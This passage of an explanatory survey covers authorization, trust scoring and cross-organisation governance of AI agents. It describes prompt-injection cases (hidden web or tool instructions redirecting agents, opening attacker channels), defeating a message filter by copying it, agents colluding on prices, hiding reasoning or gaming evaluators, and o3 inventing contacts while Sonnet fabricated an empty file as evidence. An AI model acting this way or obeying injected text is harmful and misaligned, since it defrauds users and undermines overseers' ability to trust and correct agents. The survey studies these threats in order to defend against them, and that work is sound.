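Permissions can also grow during a job. When a token lacks a permission, the server should refuse the request and list the permissions required. An assistant acting for a user should then ask for a new token that combines its old permissions with the missing ones. This is called step-up authorization. It is convenient for a long task whose needs nobody could predict, but it expands the assistant's permissions instead of narrowing them. A person may have to approve each increase. NIST compares the risk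 to an attack in which criminals send someone so many login prompts that the person eventually approves one.

The third gap concerns chains of agents. The protocol covers the link between an agent and a tool, but it gives the assistant, which is authorized to spend $2,000, no way to authorize the purchasing agent to spend $400. The July revision did not add one. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six changes to the authorization rules and finds that all of them clarify established practice, such as checking which server issued a response.

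Agent2Agent connects one agent to another. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes an exchange in three stages. First, an agent publishes an agent card, which describes what it can do. Another agent then finds the card and sends a task with the necessary details. Finally, the first agent returns a result, which may prompt further requests. Dana's assistant could use Agent2Agent to find the purchasing agent and ask it to book a room. However, the card is the purchasing agent's description of itself and does not prove that Dana approved the payment.

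Nipu and colleagues observe that both protocols standardise how agents exchange capabilities but do not specify which permissions to issue. They propose basing that decision on a trust score. Dantuluri and Sundi do not grade Agent2Agent, a strange omission from a study of delegation between agents.

### Official work on agent identity

NIST has begun work on these questions but has not yet produced a standard for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from February, ask how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to handle delegation on someone's behalf, and how to connect an agent's identity to a human approval. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published a summary of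 them and is still collecting comments, as its cybersecurity centre reports on the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's replacement for "AI".)

The project focuses on agents inside a company, where administrators can control both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues postpone work on outside agents from untrusted sources, which also postpones most of the problem of agreements between organisations.

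NIST's post gives firmer advice, recommending that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, connected to the person or system that operates it. It also recommends short-lived, narrowly limited tokens, which existing standards support. The post mentions an emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, that would carry permissions along a chain of people and agents and help narrow them at each hand-over. If developers adopt it, this specification could fill part of the gap that Dantuluri and Sundi describe.

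### Harm within the limits

A subtler hidden instruction on the web page could have told the purchasing agent to book a non-refundable room at the right hotel for the wrong week. The broker would have approved the payment because the token was valid and belonged to the purchasing agent, and the price was below $400.

Dantuluri and Sundi's claim that the broker blocks the confused deputy therefore needs qualification. They define this threat as an authorised agent being put to an unintended use, but a broker that checks authority can stop such a use only when it exceeds the token's limits. Their first security goal is more modest, requiring only that a hijacked agent cannot exceed the authority delegated to it.

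Shi and colleagues give a harder example. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links. Both uses need the same permission, so checking it cannot distinguish one from the other.

They also offer a proof that fixed permissions fail. It uses an agent that runs an arbitrary computer program and deletes the whole system if, and only if, the program stops. Anyone who could always predict whether such an agent would attempt the deletion could also predict whether any program will stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this. So no method can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt something forbidden.

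The proof is a good reason not to rely on vetting agents before they run, but it is not an objection to using a broker. A broker does not need to predict the deletion, because it can refuse the request when the agent makes it. The email example is a better objection to brokers, because the agent in that example never requests anything forbidden.

Limits still help by capping the loss. A $400 token limits direct payment losses to $400 if the broker also enforces the total. This makes it harder for a partner to behave well until a large payment arrives and then steal it, because that payment would need a new token. Limits are much less useful for permissions that do not involve money. Permission to read a single email is very narrow, but if that email contains a password reset link, the reader may gain control of an entire account.

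Tighter limits would catch more misuse. If Dana specified the dates as well as the hotel, the broker would refuse a booking for the wrong week. But she would have to know the details before the assistant had found them, and each wrong restriction would lead to another request for her approval. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to give an agent the least authority it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

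The log is only partly useful afterwards. Enterprise Security Tech's report on security guidance for companies that use agents describes how compromised agents with excessive permissions can approve payments or change contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs. A compromised agent that stayed within narrow permissions would be at least as hard to spot. A governor reading the record of Dana's booking would find a valid token, the right hotel and a price under the limit. It would need her travel dates to notice that anything was wrong.

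## Trust scores that decide what an agent may do

A trust score makes an agent's permissions depend partly on its conduct. Software turns evidence about the agent into a number, usually between 0 and 1, and grants a permission only while that number is high enough. Dana's broker doesn't use trust scores, so it enforces the same $400 limit whether the purchasing agent has a perfect record or made mistakes on its last ten bookings.

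Researchers were calculating trust long before language models existed. Marsh's 1994 thesis, *Formalising trust as a computational concept*, set out a way to calculate it that programmers could build into software. It scores trust from −1, for complete distrust, up to but not including +1, because Marsh thought that trusting someone without weighing any evidence was not trust at all. It also gives a separate score for each kind of situation, since Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane.

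### Scoring past dealings

A simple formula for scoring a track record comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The score is the expected chance that the next job will go well, if every success rate is equally plausible before the first job. A newcomer scores 0.5. An agent with 48 good outcomes and 2 bad ones scores 49/52, or about 0.94.

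If those fifty jobs were $20 taxi bookings, 0.94 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next taxi booking will go well, but a poor guide to the agent's first $5,000 payment. The payment may need different skills, and an agent waiting for a bigger prize would not have cheated over $20. The score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, since an agent with 15 good outcomes and no bad ones scores 0.94 too.

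Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to outcomes of valuable transactions. If a $5,000 payment counts as one full outcome, a $20 booking counts as 0.004. The 48 good bookings then add up to 0.192 and the 2 bad ones to 0.008, for a score of 1.192/2.2, or 0.54. This is barely above a stranger's score, which seems right for an agent that has never handled a large payment.

Old outcomes also count for less over time, because an agent may change. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, each outcome counts for 90% as much after every new job. This makes the score respond faster to changes in behavior, but it also means that even an agent that never fails cannot score above about 0.92. After twenty more jobs, a betrayal counts for only 12% of its original weight.

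### Trust-Gated Capability Control

A single track record can hide a serious fault if the agent does well at everything else. Nipu and colleagues therefore score five layers of trust:

1. Epistemic: whether the agent's claims are reliable and its confidence is justified.
2. Behavioural: whether it cooperates and acts as intended.
3. Role: whether it keeps to its assigned job.
4. Social: whether it is accountable to others.
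5. Institutional: whether it follows the system's governance.

Each layer needs a pass-or-fail check, such as an audit or a test of the agent's confidence, but the paper does not specify one for every layer. The score is the share of checks passed, weighted so that older results count less and failures count more. If failures count triple, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13.

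A low score in one layer then lowers the scores of the layers that depend on it. The system multiplies a dependent layer's score by 1 − *c* × (1 − *T*), where *T* is the score of the layer it depends on and *c* is the strength of the dependence, from 0 to 1. For example, the behavioural score depends on the epistemic score, because good behaviour is of little use in an agent that is usually wrong. If an agent has a behavioural score of 0.9 and an epistemic score of 0.3, its behavioural score falls to 0.9 × 0.65, or 0.585, when *c* is 0.5, and to 0.27 when *c* is 1.

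Nipu and colleagues combine the layers' scores with a generalised mean, which raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. A *p* of 1 gives the arithmetic mean and a *p* of −1 gives the harmonic mean. As *p* becomes more negative, the agent's overall score approaches that of its weakest layer. Trust-Gated Capability Control always uses a negative *p*.

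The choice makes a large difference. The table uses four equally weighted scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3) and three invented thresholds, and leaves out any dependence between layers.

| Method | Combined score | Search for hotels (0.35) | Hold a room (0.55) | Pay (0.70) |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generalised mean, *p* = −6 | 0.38 | Yes | No | No |
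| Lowest score | 0.30 | No | No | No |

The deployer sets a threshold for each permission and can also require a minimum score in particular layers. Paying for Dana's hotel might require a combined score of 0.70 and an epistemic score of at least 0.80. The system recalculates the scores at every step and withdraws the permission as soon as either condition fails.

Nipu and colleagues prove that the combined score is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest layer's score. With five equal weights and a *p* of −6, that multiple is 1.31, so an agent with one layer at 0.3 cannot score above 0.39, however agreeable it is. They base their claim to have broken the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox on this limit.

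The proof relies only on the generalised mean, so it would hold even if low scores did not spread between layers. The spreading also penalises ordinary agents. For example, an agent that passes 90% of its checks in every layer scores 0.75 in each. If the other four layers depend fully on the epistemic one, their scores fall to 0.56 and the combined score falls to 0.58.

The weights also shift towards whichever layers have recently caused the most harm, which makes the combined score less sensitive to problems in the others. If the weight of a layer with little recent harm fell to 1%, that layer's score could drop to 0.3 while the rest stayed at 0.9, and the combined score would still be 0.63. A separate minimum score for that layer would detect the drop, but only if the deployer had set one.

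### What the simulation tested

All the experiments are numerical simulations of a single agent, with no language model, tools or messages. For the first 80 steps, the agent passes about 90% of its checks in every layer. An attacker's plan then takes effect, and the agent passes only 30% of its epistemic checks while still passing 93% of its behavioural ones. The system withdraws a high-risk permission if the combined score falls below 0.55. Over 400 runs, it did so an average of 3.1 steps after the plan took effect.

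Two further results confirm only that the code does the arithmetic correctly. The combined score stayed within its proven bounds in 20,000 random trials, and the simulated layer scores came within 0.007 of the values the formula predicts.

The threshold that withdrew permissions so quickly would probably also take them from honest agents quite often. After 80 steps at a 90% pass rate, three steps at the new rate would lower the epistemic score only from 0.75 to about 0.68. The combined score must already have been close to 0.55 for so small a drop to take it below that threshold. Bad luck alone would put an honest agent's epistemic score at 0.68 or lower about one time in six. Nipu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate.

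The simulated attacker is also easier to detect because it starts getting facts wrong when it turns malicious. An agent that meant to steal Dana's money could know every hotel price and pass every epistemic check. Even an attacker that gave itself away would keep its permissions for about three steps, and it would need only one to make a fraudulent payment.

### The ratio of trust to risk

Shi and colleagues score the proposed action instead of the agent's record, so their method can at least be applied to a first large payment. They divide trust by risk, and the inputs in their examples range from 0 to 1.

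Trust is the product of five numbers. Three concern the agent's beliefs: how reliable its information source is, how confident the model is, and whether it reaches the same conclusion when asked repeatedly. The other two concern its plan: how trustworthy the tool is and how safe the tool's output will be to read. Risk is the largest of three numbers, which measure how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far the damage could spread.

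If the ratio of trust to risk reaches an upper threshold, the agent acts. Between the two thresholds the agent must ask the user, and below the lower one the system refuses. Shi and colleagues suggest that trust should normally exceed risk, and give 1.0 as an example of the lower threshold.

The paper works through two cases. In December 2025, users' WeChat and Alipay accounts were reportedly frozen because the agent on the Doubao AI Phone tapped the screen faster than any person could while trying to buy tickets. In the second case, which is invented, a web advertisement contains a hidden instruction for an agent to transfer $100.

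| Case | Trust | Risk | Ratio | Required ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rapid tapping | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Hidden transfer order | 0.027 | 1.0 | 0.027 | 1.5 |

Shi and colleagues offer these cases as empirical validation, but they assigned the numbers themselves, so the cases only illustrate the method. The responses also do not always follow the rule. A ratio of 0.027 is far below any plausible threshold for refusal, yet the system asks the user whether to go ahead with the transfer, and a tired user might approve it.

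A deeper problem is that the riskiest actions may never reach the threshold. If no trust input can exceed 1, an action with a risk of 1.0 can't have a ratio above 1.0, so a transfer that Dana typed in herself would miss the required 1.5 even with perfect trust. Multiplying the inputs makes this worse because small doubts accumulate. Five inputs of 0.95 give a trust of only 0.77, so at a risk of 0.9 the ratio is 0.86 and the system refuses. Lower thresholds would fix this, but someone would have to choose them by testing the method on real actions.

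The most useful input is probably the source of the instruction. The hidden order scores badly mainly because it came from a web page, which gets 0.1 for reliability, while an authenticated user's request gets the highest level of trust. Scoring the source could help against attacks that stay within an agent's permissions, which the broker cannot stop. But a fixed rule against transferring money on a web page's instructions would have the same effect here without a ratio. Shi and colleagues present the framework as a way to organise research on agent security, not as a rigid guide.

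### Judging each message

Trust-Gated Capability Control scores agents, as does Governance-as-a-Service, a rule-based governor described later, which calls its score the Trust Factor. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each message between agents and blocks the bad ones. A message can fail on factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity or quality of language.

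Their method, A-Trust, runs the message through a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and records its attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it processes the next. The researchers found that different faults produced different patterns of attention. They trained six simple statistical classifiers, one for each fault, on more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message had exactly one fault. A-Trust measures attention in its own model, so it also works when a company rents the agents' models and cannot see inside them.

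He and colleagues tested A-Trust on small teams of agents answering physics, maths, programming and general questions, under four kinds of attack. It detected between 77% and 90% of malicious messages, compared with 50% to 68% for a method that asked a language model to rate each message. Its detection rates were similar when the agents ran on the stronger GPT-4o. A-Trust took 0.41 seconds per message, while the rating method took 11.71.

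In one attack, an intruder altered messages so that the team would refuse its task. In a team where every agent could message every other, the attack succeeded on 94.6% of physics questions without protection and 23.5% with A-Trust.

A-Trust also flagged 7% to 10% of messages on questions that unattacked teams answered correctly. At that rate, if one message in a hundred were malicious, roughly nine in ten of the messages it blocked would be harmless. He and colleagues state that accuracy without an attack fell by less than 2%, but their results show the error rate rising by as much as 4.1 percentage points, from 28.7% to 32.8% on programming.

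The method is weakest at detecting factual errors. On the training collection, the factual classifier missed 9% of false messages and flagged 33% of messages that had no factual fault. The method therefore sends uncertain cases to another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checks them with a web search.

A message can also pass all six tests and still do harm. An order to book Dana's hotel for the wrong week can be clear, relevant, grammatical and free of false statements.

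He and colleagues also use the message scores to judge agents. The system removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over its last 20 tasks break a rule. In tests, this removed every malicious agent and no harmless ones, but those attackers misbehaved persistently. An agent that sent one message per task could send 16 bad messages in every 20 without being removed.

In the paper, He and colleagues argue that the message filter and the record together would expose a sleeper, but they did not test this. They also say an attacker could not practise against the filter, because outsiders would have no access to it. But they have published their code and training messages, and Llama 3.1 8B is freely available, so an attacker could build a close copy of the filter and rewrite a message until it passed.

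### What it costs to earn a score

All of these methods depend on inputs that may be wrong or easy to fake. Ratings are an old example. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites a finding by Resnick and colleagues that eBay ratings were almost always positive, and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were closely correlated. This suggests that people returned favours and retaliated. Nipu and colleagues assume that each layer's check gives useful information, and their weights require someone to work out which layer caused each harmful episode. Shi and colleagues list stopping attackers from faking the model's confidence as an open problem. GPT-4o wrote the training examples for four of He and colleagues' six faults, and these examples may not resemble what real attackers write.

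Complicated formulas make bad inputs harder to notice. With five layers, Trust-Gated Capability Control needs up to ten numbers for the dependences between layers, in addition to its thresholds. *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter in an online textbook, says that trust models have become indecipherable to people without a PhD in mathematics. If a score blocks Dana's hotel booking, someone at her company should be able to find out why.

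Even accurate inputs do not help if an agent can easily earn a good score and then exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through just before completion.

The same fraud could be very cheap for software. Under the basic formula, an agent with no failures reaches a score of 0.9 after eight jobs. If each honest taxi booking costs a fraudster $1, reaching that score, which unlocks $5,000 payments, costs $8. Counting each failure three times does not raise that cost, because the agent has no failures until the theft.

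Weighting jobs by value helps much more. If a $5,000 payment counts as one outcome, the agent needs $40,000 of successful business to reach 0.9. Two colluding agents could still send the same $5,000 back and forth in eight payments and rate each one a success. With a 1% fee on each payment, the trick would cost $400, which is still less than a thief could gain. A score protects a permission only if earning the score costs more than the agent could gain by abusing the permission.

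Jøsang and Ismail also assume that no agent can change its identity. If agents could, any agent with a score below 0.5 would do better to return as a newcomer. Starting newcomers near zero would remove that advantage, but it would also shut out honest newcomers before they could prove themselves.

Low scores are generally better evidence than high ones, because a dishonest agent has a strong reason to fake success and little reason to fake failure. Dana's company could therefore lower the purchasing agent's $400 limit automatically when its score falls, but require Dana's approval for any increase. The company would still have to control who can submit ratings, or a competitor could block the agent with false complaints.

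## Agents that belong to different organisations

Dana's company can lower its own purchasing agent's limit at any time, but it can't do this to a supplier's agent. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules. In open environments, no common authority governs the interacting agents.

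Suppose Dana's office needs 20 laptops at about $900 each, and its purchasing agent orders them from a supplier's agent. The supplier could be the company's own warehouse, a firm on a marketplace both companies have joined, or a stranger the agent found on the web. The order could be worded the same way in each case, but the authority behind it would differ.

| | Company's own warehouse | Firm on a shared marketplace | Stranger on the web |
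|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the transcripts? | The company reads both. | Each firm reads its own. The marketplace reads what its rules make firms share. | Each side reads only its own. |
| Who can stop an agent? | The company can stop either. | Each firm can stop its own. The marketplace can suspend both from trading. | Each side can stop only its own. |
| Who sets the rules? | The company | The members or the marketplace's operator | Nobody, apart from voluntary standards |
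| Who bears a loss? | The company | Whoever the agreement names, perhaps after a dispute | Usually the buyer, unless it can find the seller |

The bottom row goes further than Reid and colleagues do, since they mostly leave the division of losses to contracts and dispute procedures.

Purchases with an agent on each side are still uncommon. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people negotiate for the suppliers. A company can also change tiers without meaning to. This happens when a supplier builds a sales agent to serve people and a customer then sends an agent of its own.

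Reid and colleagues examine four governance practices that come under strain when agents interact:

- Attribution: working out which agents, and which principals behind them, caused an outcome.
- Authorisation: ensuring that each agent acts on a mandate from its principal.
- Oversight: keeping agents' activity visible enough for the people responsible to understand it and intervene.
- Evaluation: establishing that the whole system is fit for its purpose, both before and during use.

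### One company owns both agents

When the laptops come from the company's own warehouse, the main danger is misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which miscoordination between agents caused about a third of failures in multi-agent systems. In their own example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

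The matching control is a structured handoff, a form with fixed fields. If the field for the departure airport is empty, the booking agent has to ask. A form for Dana's laptops would have fields for the model, quantity, address and date. A governor could check each field, but these checks would not reveal that somebody had typed 200 instead of 20.

False beliefs can also spread between agents. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

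Labelling each file with its author and the evidence behind it would have made the empty file easier to spot. Reid and colleagues also suggest mixing models from different developers, but the Village already did that and the error still spread. Agreement between models isn't strong evidence either. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If agents vote, each should at least answer before seeing the others' answers.

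Attribution can fail even with complete logs, because some harms result from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend assigning accountability in advance to a role, such as the owner of the purchasing process. This is fairly easy inside one company, because the company bears the loss whichever agent went wrong.

Evaluation is harder because agents that are safe individually can still fail together. The company has to test the assembled system, for example by corrupting a message between two agents and checking whether the others contain or amplify the error. The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and each test needs repeating because the same starting point can lead to different results. Reid and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation methods as an open problem.

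They describe a related problem for the people who approve new systems. A conventional risk assessment lists everything a system will do. Nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent, so many agents never get past the experimental stage. Assessors could approve each of the agent's plans instead of the agent itself, or let the agent build up a record as an apprentice would. Companies also rarely publish the failures they catch internally, so assessors have little to learn from except public disasters.

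### Two companies under shared rules

On a marketplace, Dana's company and the supplier share an agreement and some infrastructure, such as a messaging system and a register of agents. The two agents may still use the same words differently. Suppose Dana's agent orders the laptops with a Friday deadline. Her company means delivery by Friday, but the supplier's agent takes it to mean dispatch. The laptops arrive on Tuesday, and Dana's company spends $3,000 renting replacements.

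Each transcript shows an agent doing its job properly. A structured form would not have helped, because both agents would have put Friday in the field marked "deadline". Reid and colleagues propose that the agreement define such terms and specify how to settle disputes about them. If the agreement in this case defines a deadline as the delivery date, the supplier is in breach, and nobody has to prove that its agent malfunctioned.

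Authority can also change during a negotiation. In another example, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. Several days into the bargaining, the buyer realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than the new limit. Inside one company, someone could cancel the order, but here the supplier may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

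The agent should therefore check its authority again just before it commits. The marketplace could also require both agents to issue matching statements of the terms, and allow a cooling-off period before the deal becomes final. A broker that refuses payments above a limit only partly replaces these controls, because the company may already owe the money by the time its agent tries to pay.

Companies on a marketplace also have competing interests. Suppose several suppliers' agents, each told to maximise its own profit, quote prices for 20 laptops that Dana's company is buying. Each agent may learn that its rivals match any price cut and follow any price rise. If the price rises from $900 to $990 per laptop, Dana's company pays $1,800 more, even though no supplier asked its agent to collude and no agent sent a message about colluding. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and others on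 German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate.

A supplier that monitors its own agent has little reason to look for collusion, because it profits when its agent colludes. Reid and colleagues therefore want the marketplace to compare price movements across all the sellers and suspend agents that appear to collude. That is a good reason to put a governor above the individual companies, but their plan has two weaknesses. They expect suppliers to read their agents' reasoning, report signs of collusion and withdraw the agents, even though suppliers profit from the collusion. They also treat a marketplace that introduces its own agents as just another participant, although it would be monitoring its own competitors.

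Similar price rises can also have an innocent cause, such as a shortage of memory chips, so a marketplace that suspended sellers automatically would sometimes punish honest ones.

The marketplace needs records from both sides to investigate a disputed order. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company cryptographically sign the record of its own agent's actions and add it to a shared log that reveals tampering. The signature stops a company from changing its account later, but it doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

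Neither company can test the whole system alone, because it cannot put the other's agent in its own test environment. Each can imitate the other's agent, but the results depend on its guesses about how that agent works. Joint testing would be better, but methods for it are at an early stage. Reid and colleagues also warn that software vendors may adopt incompatible standards for identifying agents, and no institution has clearly taken on connecting them.

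### No common authority

Suppose the purchasing agent finds an unknown seller on the web who offers the laptops for $700 each. Dana's company doesn't know who owns the seller's agent, and could lose $14,000 if the laptops never arrive.

The seller may have excellent reviews from a hundred other agents, all of which it controls. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. The defence is to tie each agent's identity to a verified principal, so that a hundred endorsements from one owner count as one.

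Somebody would have to issue those identities. Reid and colleagues compare this task to the work of Let's Encrypt, a free service whose automatic certificates helped make encrypted websites almost universal. No equivalent exists for agents, and no organisation has both the standing and the funding to create one. They add that a reputation system would have to encourage negative reports, because language models that summarise reviews tend to give praise too much weight.

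Tools are another route for attacks. Dana's agent might use a free tool from a public directory to compare laptop prices, and the tool's results could contain a hidden instruction to forward the company's data. The same instruction could reach every company that uses the tool, even if they have never dealt with one another. Publishers can sign their tools so that agents can check where they came from, but a signature does not show that a tool is harmless. Agents also need to treat whatever a tool returns as information and never follow instructions in it.

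A company can end up in this tier by accident. A supplier's agent on the marketplace could send Dana's agent a link and propose finishing the deal in a private chat that the marketplace can't see. Zenity Labs, a security company, demonstrated something similar, using a hidden instruction to make an agent open a new chat channel to an attacker. Restricting an agent to an approved list of services would prevent most switches of this kind.

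Reid and colleagues describe two ways for a company to run an agent among other organisations' agents. The company can restrict what its agent does, for instance by letting it collect quotes but having Dana approve every purchase. Or it can give the agent more freedom but have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, which the researchers call polycentric governance. Much of the infrastructure for the second option does not exist yet, so restricting the agent is more realistic for now.

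Their evidence is also thinnest here. They acknowledge that nobody has observed agents taking over shared infrastructure at scale, and several of their examples are hypothetical. Open commerce may also gain some authorities. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets the merchant and the card issuer recognise purchases made by agents. If Dana's company paid that way, it might recover some of its money through the card's dispute procedure.

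However, nobody could stop a harmful instruction spreading across many platforms. A stock exchange can use a circuit breaker to halt trading because it controls its own market, but Reid and colleagues find no body that could coordinate a halt among the operators of agent platforms. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted everyone's business. Reid and colleagues also find no organisation in a position to notice a group of agents collectively accumulating dangerous capabilities.

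The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo published in September 2026, grew out of a workshop held with the Brookings Institution in Paris. It recommends work in five areas:

- Identify: standard identifiers for agents and registries of models.
- Evaluate: tests of how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude.
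- Monitor: continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of AI systems.
- Report: ways to report incidents before they spread.
- Incentivise: liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour.

The first four overlap heavily with the Australian study. Automatic containment across companies would raise the same question of who has the authority to order it. Incentives are the more useful addition. An insurer that might have to cover Dana's $14,000 would have a reason to demand spending limits and good records, even where no regulator or marketplace required them.

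### What AI oversight depends on

Reid and colleagues would keep people involved in oversight. Automated rules would handle actions that are low-risk and reversible, and people would review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to do serious harm, with AI tools to help them search and summarise transcripts. They say companies should also test the reviewers by planting known errors among the cases, and slow the agents down when reviewers have too much to read.

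An AI evaluator becomes less reliable if developers train agents on its verdicts. An agent rewarded for passing the evaluator's checks may learn to exploit its blind spots instead of behaving well. Reid and colleagues therefore want developers to keep safety monitors' scores out of training.

The same danger applies to the chain of thought. Reid and colleagues call it "somewhat fortuitous" that today's agents reason in language people can read, which they do because they were trained on human writing. Training for speed or better results could lead agents to reason in a more compact form that people cannot follow. Penalising agents for suspicious reasoning could teach them to hide it. Having software paraphrase messages between agents blocks many hidden signals, but not all. An agent required to give a readable explanation may give one that doesn't match its actual reasoning.

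Several of their controls could therefore weaken together. Reading agents' reasoning is one of their main ways to detect collusion, and it helps investigators reconstruct failures. Dana's company can do little to keep that reasoning readable, because the developers decide how to train the models. A developer that accepted somewhat worse performance to keep reasoning readable might lose customers to one that did not. Spending limits and cooling-off periods would still work, since they do not require anyone to understand why an agent acted.

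### Whether a governor agent can satisfy the law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people can "effectively" oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the summary in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should understand what a system can and cannot do, interpret its outputs correctly and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system safely.

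The duty does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. For systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, it applies from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems that are part of products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another delay.

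The Annex III list covers areas such as recruitment, credit checks, education and law enforcement, but not ordering laptops. An agent that buys office equipment would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, however much it spent. But if the supplier sold laptops on credit to self-employed people and its agent decided who qualified, that agent would probably be high-risk.

Say it makes 2,000 credit decisions a day, of which 2%, or 40, are wrong. A person who spent six minutes on each decision would need 200 hours to review a single day's work. The supplier adds a governor with a miss rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and people review only what it flags:

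| | Wrong decisions | Sound decisions | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged and reviewed by a person | 30 | 98 | 128 |
| Passed without human review | 10 | 1,862 | 1,872 |

Reviewing 128 cases takes just under 13 hours, which two people could manage. They may well provide more effective oversight than 25 people approving applications by rote. Article 14, as summarised above, concerns what overseers can understand and do, and does not obviously require them to examine every output. This is the best argument that a company may use a governor to meet its duty.

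The governor cannot be the overseer, though, because the duty concerns human beings. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies using high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing them are competent. Srikumar and Nguyen give an example of the competence required. When software flags a possible violation in a bank's checks on new clients, a person has to judge whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory.

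Ten wrong decisions a day also reach customers without anyone looking at them, and the power to override a decision is of little use to a person who never learns of it. If reviewers also check 100 of the passed decisions at random each day, they spend another ten hours and find a wrong one about every two days, which is enough to estimate the miss rate over time. If reviewers see only the governor's summaries, they may shift their excessive trust from the credit agent to the governor.

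So a governor can probably help a company meet the duty, provided that competent people can read the underlying records, overrule the governor and stop the credit agent. A governor alone cannot satisfy the duty. No court has tested this reading, because the duty is not yet in force.

Even full compliance would leave a gap in oversight between organisations. The supplier's reviewers can stop the credit agent, but they cannot read the transcript of the customer's agent. If that agent invented an income figure, they would see a plausible application and a correct decision based on it. The customer's agent may not be high-risk, and then Article 14 would not require anyone to oversee it.

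## Governors that apply fixed rules

When two companies' agents trade, neither company can inspect the other's agent, but software placed between the agents can check every message. Researchers were building such software in 2004, long before language models could act through tools, and "governor" was already one of their technical terms. They called the whole arrangement an electronic institution, meaning a virtual marketplace or other meeting place whose software enforces the rules on every agent that enters. *Fencing the Open Fields* (2006) justifies these institutions on the grounds that systems open to unknown agents may need the kinds of regulation that people use among themselves.

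*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) described a program that could run any such institution from a written specification. The participants could be people or software from different developers, and some might be fraudulent, so the program was designed without assumptions about how they would behave.

One example is a market with several buyers and sellers. Traders first gather in a meeting room. When enough of them want the same commodity, a trade manager opens a trading room for it. Each room has a protocol, a diagram of the stages a conversation can reach and the messages that move it from one stage to the next. A message is valid only if the protocol allows it at the current stage and it meets any attached conditions. For instance, once all the bids and offers in a round are in, a buyer can accept only the lowest offer.

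No agent sends a message directly to another. Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu explain in *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions* that the institution attaches one governor to each agent. The governor keeps a copy of the institution's current state, checks everything its agent says against the rules, and passes on only valid messages. If Dana's purchasing agent tried to accept a $900 laptop when another seller had offered $870, its governor would discard the message and no sale would take place.

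The governor can check messages without any judgement because the agents use a formal language, in which a message either fits the protocol or doesn't. Agents built on language models write free text and choose among many tools, so their actions are much harder to compare with a list of valid ones.

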